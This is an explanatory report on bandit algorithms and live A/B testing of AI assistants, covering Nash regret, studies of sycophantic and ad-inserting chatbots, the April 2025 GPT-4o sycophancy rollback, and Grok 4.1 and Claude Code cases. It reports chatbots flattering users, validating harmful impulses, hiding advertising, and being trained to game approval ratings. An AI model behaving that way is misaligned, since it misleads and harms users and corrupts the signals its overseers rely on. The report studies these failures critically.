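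Suppose the best arm is worth 0.7 and ten users arrive. Policy A gives everyone an arm worth 0.6. Policy B gives eight users the best arm and two an arm worth 0.2. Both average 0.6, so both have an average regret of 0.1. The geometric mean is 0.6 under policy A but about 0.545 under policy B, so Nash regret is 0.1 for A and 0.155 for B. A single user with an expected reward of zero would bring the geometric mean to zero, however well the others fared. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) concludes that an algorithm can do well on this measure only if the expected reward is high enough in every round.

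Barman and colleagues prove that standard UCB has no meaningful guarantee on Nash regret. UCB1 tries every arm once in a set order, so if the first arm is worthless, the first user's expected reward is zero. Their own algorithm starts by giving each user a random arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least μ*/k. It then switches to a UCB-style rule whose margin shrinks when an arm's average is low, so it is unlikely to return to a terrible arm.

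Their formula sets the opening phase at 16√(kT ln T / ln k) users, which is about 101,000 for two arms and a million users. Half of those users get the worse arm. So the algorithm, though built for fairness, exposes about 50,500 people to the worse system, compared with 33,600 in the fixed A/B test for a one-point difference. The factor of 16 is there to make the proof work, and a smaller one might be enough in practice.

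Nash regret also measures fairness only in expected rewards. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) objects that it averages over the algorithm's random choices before taking the geometric mean. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two users gets an arm worth 0.9 and which gets one worth 0.1. Each has an expected reward of 0.5, so the geometric mean is 0.5, as if they were treated equally. But one user always gets 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the geometric mean of those rewards is 0.3. The paper proposes a trajectory-wise version based on the sequence of arms users received, and regret on this version can never be lower than on the original.

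*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) covers a family of averages called p-means. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean, and lower values put still more weight on the users who fare worst. At p = −1, policy B's regret rises to 0.233. But Nash regret requires rewards that are never negative, which makes it sensitive to where zero lies. Cursor scores a rejected suggestion at −0.25, so it would have to shift its whole scale up before using Nash regret. Such a shift changes the result even though it leaves everyone as well off as before. Adding 1 to every reward in the ten-user example cuts policy B's Nash regret from 0.155 to 0.114.

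Nash regret and ordinary regret differ little in a typical A/B test. If half of users get an arm with 70% approval and half get one with 69%, the ordinary and geometric means differ only in the fifth decimal place. Rare harms barely lower an arm's average approval, so reweighting approval rates can't reveal them. Nash regret protects users only when the reward reflects how badly they fared.

### When ratings and welfare point in opposite directions

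Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery from an AI assistant affects people who ask it for advice about a quarrel. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight turns. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, but one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

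People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower after a sycophantic reply in one experiment and 21% lower in the other. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologized or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

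A bandit running the live-chat experiment with rated quality as its reward would have moved people towards the flattering chatbot. The quality gap was 0.46 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight times the gap in the one-point A/B test. The regret calculation would have counted the people who got the critical chatbot as the ones worse off, and left out the other person in each quarrel, who never used the chatbot and may have been waiting for an apology. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of this problem in a live product.

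The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery lowering people's willingness to apologize and how much from criticism raising it. The main measure was people's stated intentions right after one conversation. An apology isn't always in a person's interest either, and some participants may have been right about their quarrel. The study therefore shows that users preferred advice that made them less conciliatory, but concluding that it left them worse off requires a further judgment. Longer use might make matters worse, since Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that her own research found sycophancy tends to increase the longer people talk to a model.

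Hidden advertising is a second case. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. For about half an hour, 179 people used either this chatbot or a version without ads. Of those shown ads, some saw a small "Sponsored" link and others had no warning. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, people shown unlabelled ads rated the chatbot as more helpful and more credible than people shown no ads did. Some took the product links for references. GPT-3.5 worked the ads in less smoothly, and people viewed the products it promoted more negatively. Each of the six groups had only about 30 people. Each person used only one version, so the study can't show that any individual preferred the ads.

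The team measured the drop in quality separately, by running a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on standard tests with and without the advertising instructions. Scores fell from 64.6% to 62.2% on a general-knowledge test and from 30.8% to 28.2% on a coding test, and barely changed on four others. Tang and colleagues' slides for *Ads That Talk Back*, a later title for the same work, report this as a loss of 2–3%. The evidence is thin, since the drops amount to about six questions out of 250 and four coding problems out of 164. A language model acting as judge also scored the advertising version lower in every category of a conversation test. That result fits better with what some participants found in their own answers, such as a cover letter for a teaching job that included a plug for the design tool Canva.

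The participants' change of mind is stronger evidence than the test scores. When the researchers asked about advertising, or people noticed the label, many called the practice manipulative, and some said they felt tricked. People using GPT-4o with labelled ads rated it lower on every quality than those with unlabelled ads. Yet about half of the people shown the label never noticed it. In the regret sum, a thumbs-up from someone who doesn't know that an advertiser shaped the answer counts as much as any other.

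## How live tests are run, and why they missed the April 2025 GPT-4o problem

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it four days later. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had run its usual checks before the launch, including an A/B test in which users liked the update.

### The steps before a launch

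OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For an update, engineers often test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one candidate. The candidate goes through offline evaluations, which involve no live users and use fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.

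Experienced staff also talk with the candidate model. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to catch problems that automated scores and A/B tests might not detect. The testers know the Model Spec, the company's written guide to how its models should behave, but they also rely on their own taste.

Poor results on a safety evaluation could block a launch at OpenAI. In early 2025 these evaluations mostly covered harm that malicious users might do with the model, and its answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

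OpenAI describes the small A/B test as the last step, but the order seems to have been different for the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, places the vibe check after the A/B test. If so, the experts were objecting to a candidate that had already won the A/B test.

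According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had also tested GPT-4o by placing an unnamed version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Early versions trained heavily on user preferences improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. So the company had seen well before April 2025 that a model can become much more popular without becoming much more capable.

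### Staged rollout and warning metrics

After a variant wins a small A/B test, the provider can release it through a staged rollout, raising its share of traffic in steps, for example from 1% to 5%, 25% and 100%. At each step, engineers watch a few warning metrics, such as error rates, waiting times and thumbs-down rates. If one crosses a limit the team set in advance, they send everyone back to the default. They usually control the split with feature flags, software switches that set which version each user gets, so they can undo a step quickly.

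Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day, and users give 0.5% of the default's answers a thumbs-down. On the first day the variant writes 1% of the answers, or 100,000, and should get about 500 thumbs-downs if it is no worse than the default. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than 70, so stopping the test at 600 would cause few false alarms. A faulty variant that doubles the rate would get about 1,000, and the test would stop. Users would have received about 500 extra bad answers, compared with 50,000 in a day under a full launch.

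The same rollout would let a flattering variant through. If people enjoy its answers, it might pass the first day with 400 thumbs-downs, and it would pass every later step for the same reason. With one step a day, everyone would also get the variant on the fourth day, too soon to notice harm that takes weeks to develop.

xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, took longer. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November 2025, when it sent a growing share of live traffic to early versions of the new model without announcing it. Over those two weeks it ran blind comparisons between the new model and the one already in service, and the new model won 64.78% of them. xAI does not give the number of comparisons, the size of the steps or any limit that would have stopped the rollout.

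### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had several improvements ready, including the new training reward based on thumbs ratings, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that each pass a test alone can still cause a problem when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while thumbs data scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs data has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer gets 0.6 in total and the flattering one gets 0.4 + 0.5w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. If w starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.15 to it, any one change leaves the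 honest answer ahead by 0.6 to 0.475, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.625 to 0.6.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was surprised that OpenAI, after years of collecting thumbs data, seemed to be using it this way for the first time. But OpenAI had already been training on another form of approval. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Low, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and staff trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the users' choices. Some employees had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

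The engineers built many candidates, and the company live-tested a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Staff called one of them HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. If the Times's account is right, managers overruled people who had correctly identified the problem, rather than a vague feeling that something was off.

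OpenAI considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company then monitored early use for two days, so most of its monitoring took place after all users had the new version.

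Complaints came quickly. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt, which alters a model's behaviour without retraining. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, gave ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

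OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too "sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH probably accounts for few of these cases because it was in service for only a few days, whereas GG was the default for much longer.

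### Why the checks let it through

The simplest cause is the missing sycophancy evaluation. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Without a sycophancy score, the experts had only an impression to weigh against several favourable numbers.

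The A/B test couldn't supply the missing evidence because it measured much the same thing as the training reward. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn approval, and the test measured user approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that training on side-by-side choices teaches a model users' preferences, which lets it "max out the score". Testing on more people would have made the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

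An A/B test also measures only differences from the default. HH was tested against GG, the version already in use, which was itself sycophantic. If both had harmed some users equally, the test would have shown no difference. A company needs an absolute standard to notice a fault that the new version shares with the current one.

OpenAI also attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer test might have helped if users tire of flattery. But complaints began almost immediately after the launch, while users in the test had been positive. The loudest critics may have differed from the average user. Flattery may also be easier to notice when thousands of people are posting examples of it than when a test user sees one pleasant answer at a time.

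Waiting longer also helps only if the company measures something better than return visits, since HH won on those too. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. It does give reason to doubt that return visits are a sign that someone is doing well.

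Averages hid any small group that fared badly. After launching a later model in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a variant cut these users' approval from 70% to zero and left everyone else's unchanged, overall approval would drop by 0.049 percentage points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a test would need about 14 million users per arm to detect that drop. In practice the average might rise, because someone in a manic state may like a chatbot that calls their plan brilliant.

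The last cause was the decision rule. OpenAI could have treated the experts' concern as a reason to wait and investigate further, but it released the update because the metrics were favourable. Willison considered this the biggest miss. However, holding back every update that bothers an expert would also delay harmless ones, and people remember this warning because it turned out to be right. Nobody outside the company knows how many earlier updates had felt slightly off to someone and then caused no trouble.

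Even so, the experts did not need to be right very often to justify a delay. If such a warning is correct one time in four, delay is worthwhile when a bad launch does more than three times as much harm as a needless delay. Delaying an update to a working product for a few weeks does users little harm, and the launch exposed up to 500 million people a week to the update.

By all accounts, the A/B test did what it was supposed to do, which was to find out which version users preferred. OpenAI admits that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, and that interpreting user feedback correctly was its own responsibility. The error in interpretation seems the greater fault, because the company's experts had already given a warning that conflicted with the test result. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal advice, people preferred the chatbot that flattered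 them, which suggests that a repeat of the test would probably have favoured HH again.

### What OpenAI changed

In its 2 May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence against a model is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and to run an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates with users who want to give feedback. In an earlier statement, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. OpenAI did not specify in either statement what level of sycophancy would stop a release, so the decision still depends on managers' judgment.

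The system card (a published safety report) that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025 includes the measurement that was missing in April. On a fixed set of prompts, the main model's sycophancy score was 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the company also found that sycophancy in live traffic was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users. This improves how the company interprets live tests, because the score doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer.

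With GPT-5, OpenAI also began to train more on live use. A router sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct.

Many users disliked GPT-5, which was less flattering than GPT-4o. Roytburg (2025) reports that a backlash over its colder manner forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, and that Altman then called the launch botched. Paying subscribers could use GPT-4o until OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day by then. The complaints show how hard OpenAI's new rule will be to follow, since a launch that improves user welfare can look like a failure in every metric of approval.

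OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a 3 October update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut responses that fell short of the company's standards for users in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI also let users choose among personalities, as it had promised in April. The New York Times quoted independent experts who agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, though one said it still failed to detect harmful patterns over long conversations.

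By December, with competition growing, Altman was asking staff for "better use of user signals" and telling them to aim for the top of LM Arena. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not dominate, and a spokeswoman said the company balances that feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to have more time to improve it. The employees' reasons may have had nothing to do with sycophancy, but OpenAI was clearly still under pressure to launch.

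In September 2025 OpenAI also announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and feature flags. *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (OpenAI, 2025) says the platform was already central to how OpenAI ships its products. Raji, Statsig's founder, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025) gives the price as $1.1 billion in stock for a firm of 150 employees. Better testing software can limit how many people a bad variant reaches, but the company still has to choose what to measure.

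### A sycophancy score that did not stop a launch

xAI did have a sycophancy score when it launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It used a test from Anthropic in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate (hydrogen is correct). A sycophantic model goes along with the suggestion. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company reports a sycophancy rate of 0.07 for Grok 4. The rate for Grok 4.1 was 0.19 when the model reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it replied directly. The rate of dishonest answers on another test rose as well, from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46.

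xAI says that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that the training worked, which would mean the model was even worse before. It launched the model anyway, three days after the two-week rollout ended. Users had preferred it in nearly two comparisons out of three, and xAI's announcement doesn't mention the sycophancy figures.

The two results measure different things. A person who misses a cat may well want a warmer reply, but that preference doesn't show whether the model gives in on chemistry. Still, the case weakens the idea that OpenAI's main problem was a missing evaluation. An evaluation protects users only if someone has decided beforehand how bad a score is acceptable. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, also gives sycophancy its own section in its 2026 *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

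### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Anthropic's problems in 2026 came from changes to a product rather than a new model. Users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, complained for weeks that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Evidence before launch | Time until reversal or fix |
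|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | Good offline scores, a winning A/B test, some expert unease | 4 days |
| Claude Code reasons less by default, 4 March 2026 | Slightly lower scores in internal tests, much shorter waits | 34 days |
| Claude Code clears old reasoning from idle sessions, 26 March 2026 | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use found no fault | 15 days |
| Claude Code gets word limits in its system prompt, 16 April 2026 | Several weeks of internal tests found no regression | 4 days |

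The first change deliberately traded quality for speed. Users could switch back to the higher setting, and Anthropic added several reminders, but most stayed on the new default. A company looking only at usage data might have concluded that they were satisfied. Anthropic reversed the change because users said they preferred more intelligence by default, with lower effort as an option for simple tasks.

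The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to discard its earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, so it gradually lost the record of why it had made its choices. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because of two unrelated experiments. One was an internal test of how the system queues messages, and the other was a change in how it displays reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions.

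The word limits capped the model's final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance that Anthropic's first set of tests had been too narrow to detect.

These changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, and Anthropic says it was hard at first to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version would have made this easier. If the share of users who complain rises from 1% to 1.2%, a company that compares this month with last month can easily put the rise down to chance or a busy week. By the same rule of thumb, a test with about 43,500 users in each group would detect this rise four times out of five.

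So avoiding experiments doesn't necessarily protect users. When a provider gives everyone a change without a comparison group, all its users bear the risk and the company learns little from their experience. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it spreads. It also promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and it reset all subscribers' usage limits as modest compensation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company rejected claims that it had not been open about the problems.

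That same week Anthropic was running a live test of its prices. ITdaily's *Anthropic tests removing Claude Code from Pro subscription* reports that the company had removed Claude Code from the cheaper Pro plan for about 2% of new subscribers. But Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, found that Anthropic had also changed its public pricing page, without an announcement, to list the tool only under the more expensive plans, and that it soon changed the page back. Developers outside the 2% therefore had reason to fear losing a tool they relied on.

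## When an assistant can learn without deliberate exploration

A company that dislikes experimenting on its users might prefer a greedy policy, which gives each user the style of answer with the highest average rating so far. But a few unlucky ratings can make it settle permanently on a worse style. Suppose 70% of users would approve of one style and 80% would approve of another, and the company tries each style once. With probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, the worse style gets a thumbs-up and the better one doesn't. The better style's average is then zero, and the worse style's one thumbs-up keeps its average above zero, so the greedy policy never tries the better style again.

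From then on, the company loses an average of 0.1 thumbs-ups per user, or 100,000 over a million users. This happens at least 14% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 14,000 thumbs-ups. An A/B test for a ten-point difference needs 300 users per style, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. Its expected loss over the same million users is about 250 thumbs-ups, mostly from the small chance that the worse style wins.

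Collecting more ratings at the start makes the trap less likely, but it is itself exploration. If the company begins with 100 ratings of each style, the better style falls below the worse one's long-run approval rate only if it gets fewer than 70 thumbs-ups, which has about a 0.6% chance.

### How varied users can do the exploring

A greedy policy does better if users differ and the company can choose a style for each question. Suppose the brief and detailed styles again have approval rates of 0.9 − 0.4x and 0.6 + 0.2x, but x can now take any value from 0 for a simple lookup to 1 for a very technical question. The detailed style is better when x is above 0.5.

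Suppose early ratings lead the company to underestimate the detailed style by 0.12 on every question. That style now looks better only when x is above 0.7. The greedy policy still uses it for the most technical questions, where users rate it higher than the company predicted. These ratings raise the estimate, and the dividing line moves back towards 0.5. The company corrects its mistake without giving anyone an answer it believed to be worse.

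This stops working if the company underestimates the detailed style by more than 0.3, because the brief style then looks better on every question and the greedy policy permanently stops using the detailed one.

Bastani and colleagues found a condition that prevents this, which they call covariate diversity (covariates are the features that describe a user or question). In their linear model, the condition is that for some positive number λ₀ and every possible vector u,

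λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The vector u is the difference between the estimated weights of two arms, so Xᵀu ≥ 0 holds for users for whom the first arm looks at least as good as the second. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much those users' contexts vary in the direction where they vary least. Whatever the company currently believes, each arm must look best for some share of users, and those users must differ in every feature, because the company can't learn how approval changes from one question to another from ratings on identical questions.

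For example, suppose a question has two features that each equal +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Reversing both signs reverses which style, brief or detailed, is predicted to be better, so each style gets about half of the users however wrong the estimates are.

Bastani and colleagues prove that with two arms, covariate diversity and a limit on how many users fall close to the dividing line between the arms, a greedy policy's regret grows only like log T, the best possible order. But covariate diversity doesn't allow constant terms, such as the 0.9 and 0.6 in the formulas for the two styles, so neither arm can have the same added advantage for every user. This probably excludes many A/B tests of model versions, since a new version may be slightly better or worse for all users.

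### Exploring only when the data require it

A company usually won't know in advance whether its users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts with a greedy policy. After the first t₀ users, it computes the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's data, which shows whether the arm has had enough users of enough different kinds. If this eigenvalue is below λ₀t/4 for any arm after t users, Greedy-First switches permanently to an algorithm that deliberately explores.

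Greedy-First's check uses only the contexts and a record of who got which arm, so running it doesn't affect users. The algorithm keeps its log T regret guarantee even without covariate diversity. If one arm is worse for everyone, the algorithm always switches to deliberate exploration eventually, because a good policy gives that arm fewer and fewer users. The company can then drop the arm instead of exploring it.

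In simulations with two arms, three features and 10,000 users, Greedy-First never switched to exploring in 2,000 runs with diverse contexts. With a constant term added, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs in one set-up and 139 of 1,000 in another. The plain greedy policy did very badly on average in both set-ups because it failed in a minority of runs and those failures were severe. Greedy-First had the lowest regret because it explored only in the runs where exploration seemed necessary.

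The team also simulated the algorithms on four sets of medical data. The greedy policy did well on two and got stuck on a third. On the fourth, which concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it had the lowest regret of any algorithm but never gave a patient the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, so never giving it added little to the total regret over the patients available. Bastani and colleagues point out that the greedy policy would have done poorly if mistakes with those patients had counted for more. An assistant could similarly fail to offer a style of answer that only a small group needs.

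*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* tested bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets. According to Bastani and colleagues, the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of others on more than 400 of them. That is encouraging, but performance was measured by total regret, as it was for warfarin.

### What a little noise can do

In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) assume much less variety. They let an adversary choose the least favourable contexts, then add a small random amount to each. This approach, called smoothed analysis, shows whether bad cases are common or disappear with slight noise. They prove that the greedy policy's regret grows no faster than about √T, the best rate any algorithm can guarantee without assumptions about diversity.

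In their basic model, each option has its own context and all options share one set of unknown weights. Suppose the features of an answer are its length and warmth, and the weights are how much users value each. A rating of any answer then helps predict the ratings of all the others. In Bastani and colleagues' model, a rating of one option gives no information about another.

*Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that with such noise, the greedy policy matches every other algorithm on the same problem, up to factors that grow like powers of log T. This result is for Bayesian regret, which averages regret over the possible weights according to how plausible they were at the start. A low average doesn't guarantee low regret for every possible set of weights.

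They show that a company could use the greedy policy's data to simulate any rival algorithm on a smaller number of users. If the number is ten times smaller, the greedy policy's data from 10,000 users is at least as informative as the rival's data from 1,000. Deliberate exploration therefore gives the rival only a limited head start.

If the noise is independent for each option and there are few options, Bayesian regret is at most about T^(1/3), where T is the number of users. If the same noise affects every option, no algorithm can guarantee better than about √T. For a million users, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

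| Work | Where the variety comes from | What a rating reveals | Regret of the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Users on both sides of any dividing line vary in every feature | Only the weights of the arm that the user got | About log T, for two arms |
| Kannan and colleagues | Small noise added to contexts that an adversary chose | Weights that all options share | About √T |
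| Raghavan and colleagues | Small noise added to contexts from a fixed distribution | Weights that all options share | Close to the best of any algorithm, and at most about T^(1/3) with few options and independent noise |

The guarantees weaken as the noise shrinks. The bound for Kannan and colleagues' setting is about √T/σ, where T is the number of users and σ is the size of the noise. With a million users and σ at 0.001, the bound is a million, which is too large to guarantee anything.

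### Why the greedy policy usually fails in theory

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) set out to find every case in which the greedy policy works. They assume the company knows the general form of the rewards but not the exact values. They say the policy succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of users, whatever ratings the company starts with. It fails if, for some amount of starting data, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

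They trace failure to a "decoy", a false belief about the rewards that the greedy policy's own data never contradict. In the opening example, the true approval rates are 70% and 80%. Suppose the company believes they are 70% and 60%. It serves the first style to everyone, sees the 70% approval it expected, and never learns that the second style would have reached 80%.

If the company knows that the two rates add up to 150%, it cannot form this false picture, because once it learns that the first style earns 70%, it can work out that the second earns 80%. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if learning the exact reward of any worse arm is enough to show that a better one exists. They prove that the greedy policy succeeds on such problems and fails on all others, provided there are finitely many possible rewards, arms and contexts. Any reasonable algorithm would also succeed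 on a self-identifiable problem, so these successes are not a particular strength of the greedy policy.

Slivkins and colleagues find that, without contexts, the greedy policy fails on almost all the common types of problem they examine. With contexts, it succeeds if rewards are linear and the contexts are diverse enough, which fits the earlier results. It fails on almost all problems in which the company knows only that similar questions and answers earn similar rewards. In that case, if the company learns that 70% of users like a brief answer, it can estimate how many would like a slightly longer one, but not how many would like a completely different reply. They conclude that success seems to need both diverse contexts and a parametric reward model, a formula with a limited set of unknown numbers that lets the company predict rewards for questions and answers very different from any it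 has tried.

The theorem's definition of failure is strict, since a policy fails if it has any nonzero chance of getting stuck. If that chance is one in a billion and the gap between the arms is 0.1, the expected loss over a million users is a ten-thousandth of a thumbs-up, yet the policy still counts as failing. A policy can also lose a lot before its regret levels off and still count as succeeding. The theorem is therefore compatible with the greedy algorithm's good results on public datasets, but it doesn't show how often a real assistant would get stuck.

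### Does an assistant meet these conditions?

The proofs about diverse contexts don't cover chatbots, so applying them to one takes some inference. The 202,000 prompts that Asghari and colleagues used were all different and covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and more. That variety should help a company choose between styles that suit different questions. It would help much less with a new model that looks slightly worse on every question after a few bad ratings, because a greedy policy would not choose it for any prompt. A new model also starts with no user ratings, so the company still needs some kind of initial test.

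Word sampling gives an assistant a second source of variety. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study training on human preferences, in which developers usually penalize a model for moving far from a reference model (typically an earlier version of itself). If rewards R(x, a) lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty is

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(η R(x, a)),

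where x is the prompt, a is the answer, π₀ is the reference model and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy therefore never stops using an answer that the reference model might give.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives B 1% of the time. The company wrongly estimates that B is worth 0 and A is worth 1. With η at 2, the model still gives B about once in 730 answers, so ratings can eventually correct the mistake. With η at 10, it gives B only about once in two million answers.

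Wu and colleagues prove that, under this penalty, regret grows like log T for a method that uses its current estimates with no bonus for uncertainty. Their bound also contains a factor of e^η, which is about 7 when η is 2 and about 22,000 when η is 10. In their simulations, the method did about as well as more complicated ones that deliberately explore.

This result comes closest to an assistant, but the method would be hard to use on live users. In each round, it compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference model. In a live product, half of the answers would therefore come from a system that is probably older and weaker, which is itself a lot of exploration. Regret is also measured against the best policy under the penalty, and that policy may rarely give a good answer. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 tries and η is 2, that policy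 gives it at most about once in 1,350.

Experiments on assistants mostly show that learning is slow when it relies on the randomness of the model's own sampling. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) reports that methods that explore deliberately have outperformed those that rely only on this randomness, in both theory and experiments. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), a reward model trained on 6,400 comparisons selected by the algorithm was about as accurate as one trained on 30,000 random comparisons. The comparisons came from a stored dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether a live assistant would get permanently stuck without deliberate exploration. A large company might accept needing nearly five times as many ratings if its users supply them anyway.

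Some of these guarantees weaken as the number of possible answers grows. Raghavan and colleagues' bound for independent noise is about K^(2/3) × T^(1/3) for K options and T users. With a million users, the bound is about 160 for two options, but for a million options it is a million, which guarantees nothing. But most possible answers to a question are rewordings of one another, and losing the best wording matters little if many others are nearly as good. Slivkins and colleagues cite results in which the greedy policy does well when very many options are close to the best. The danger is that the policy drops a whole kind of answer, such as asking a question before giving advice.

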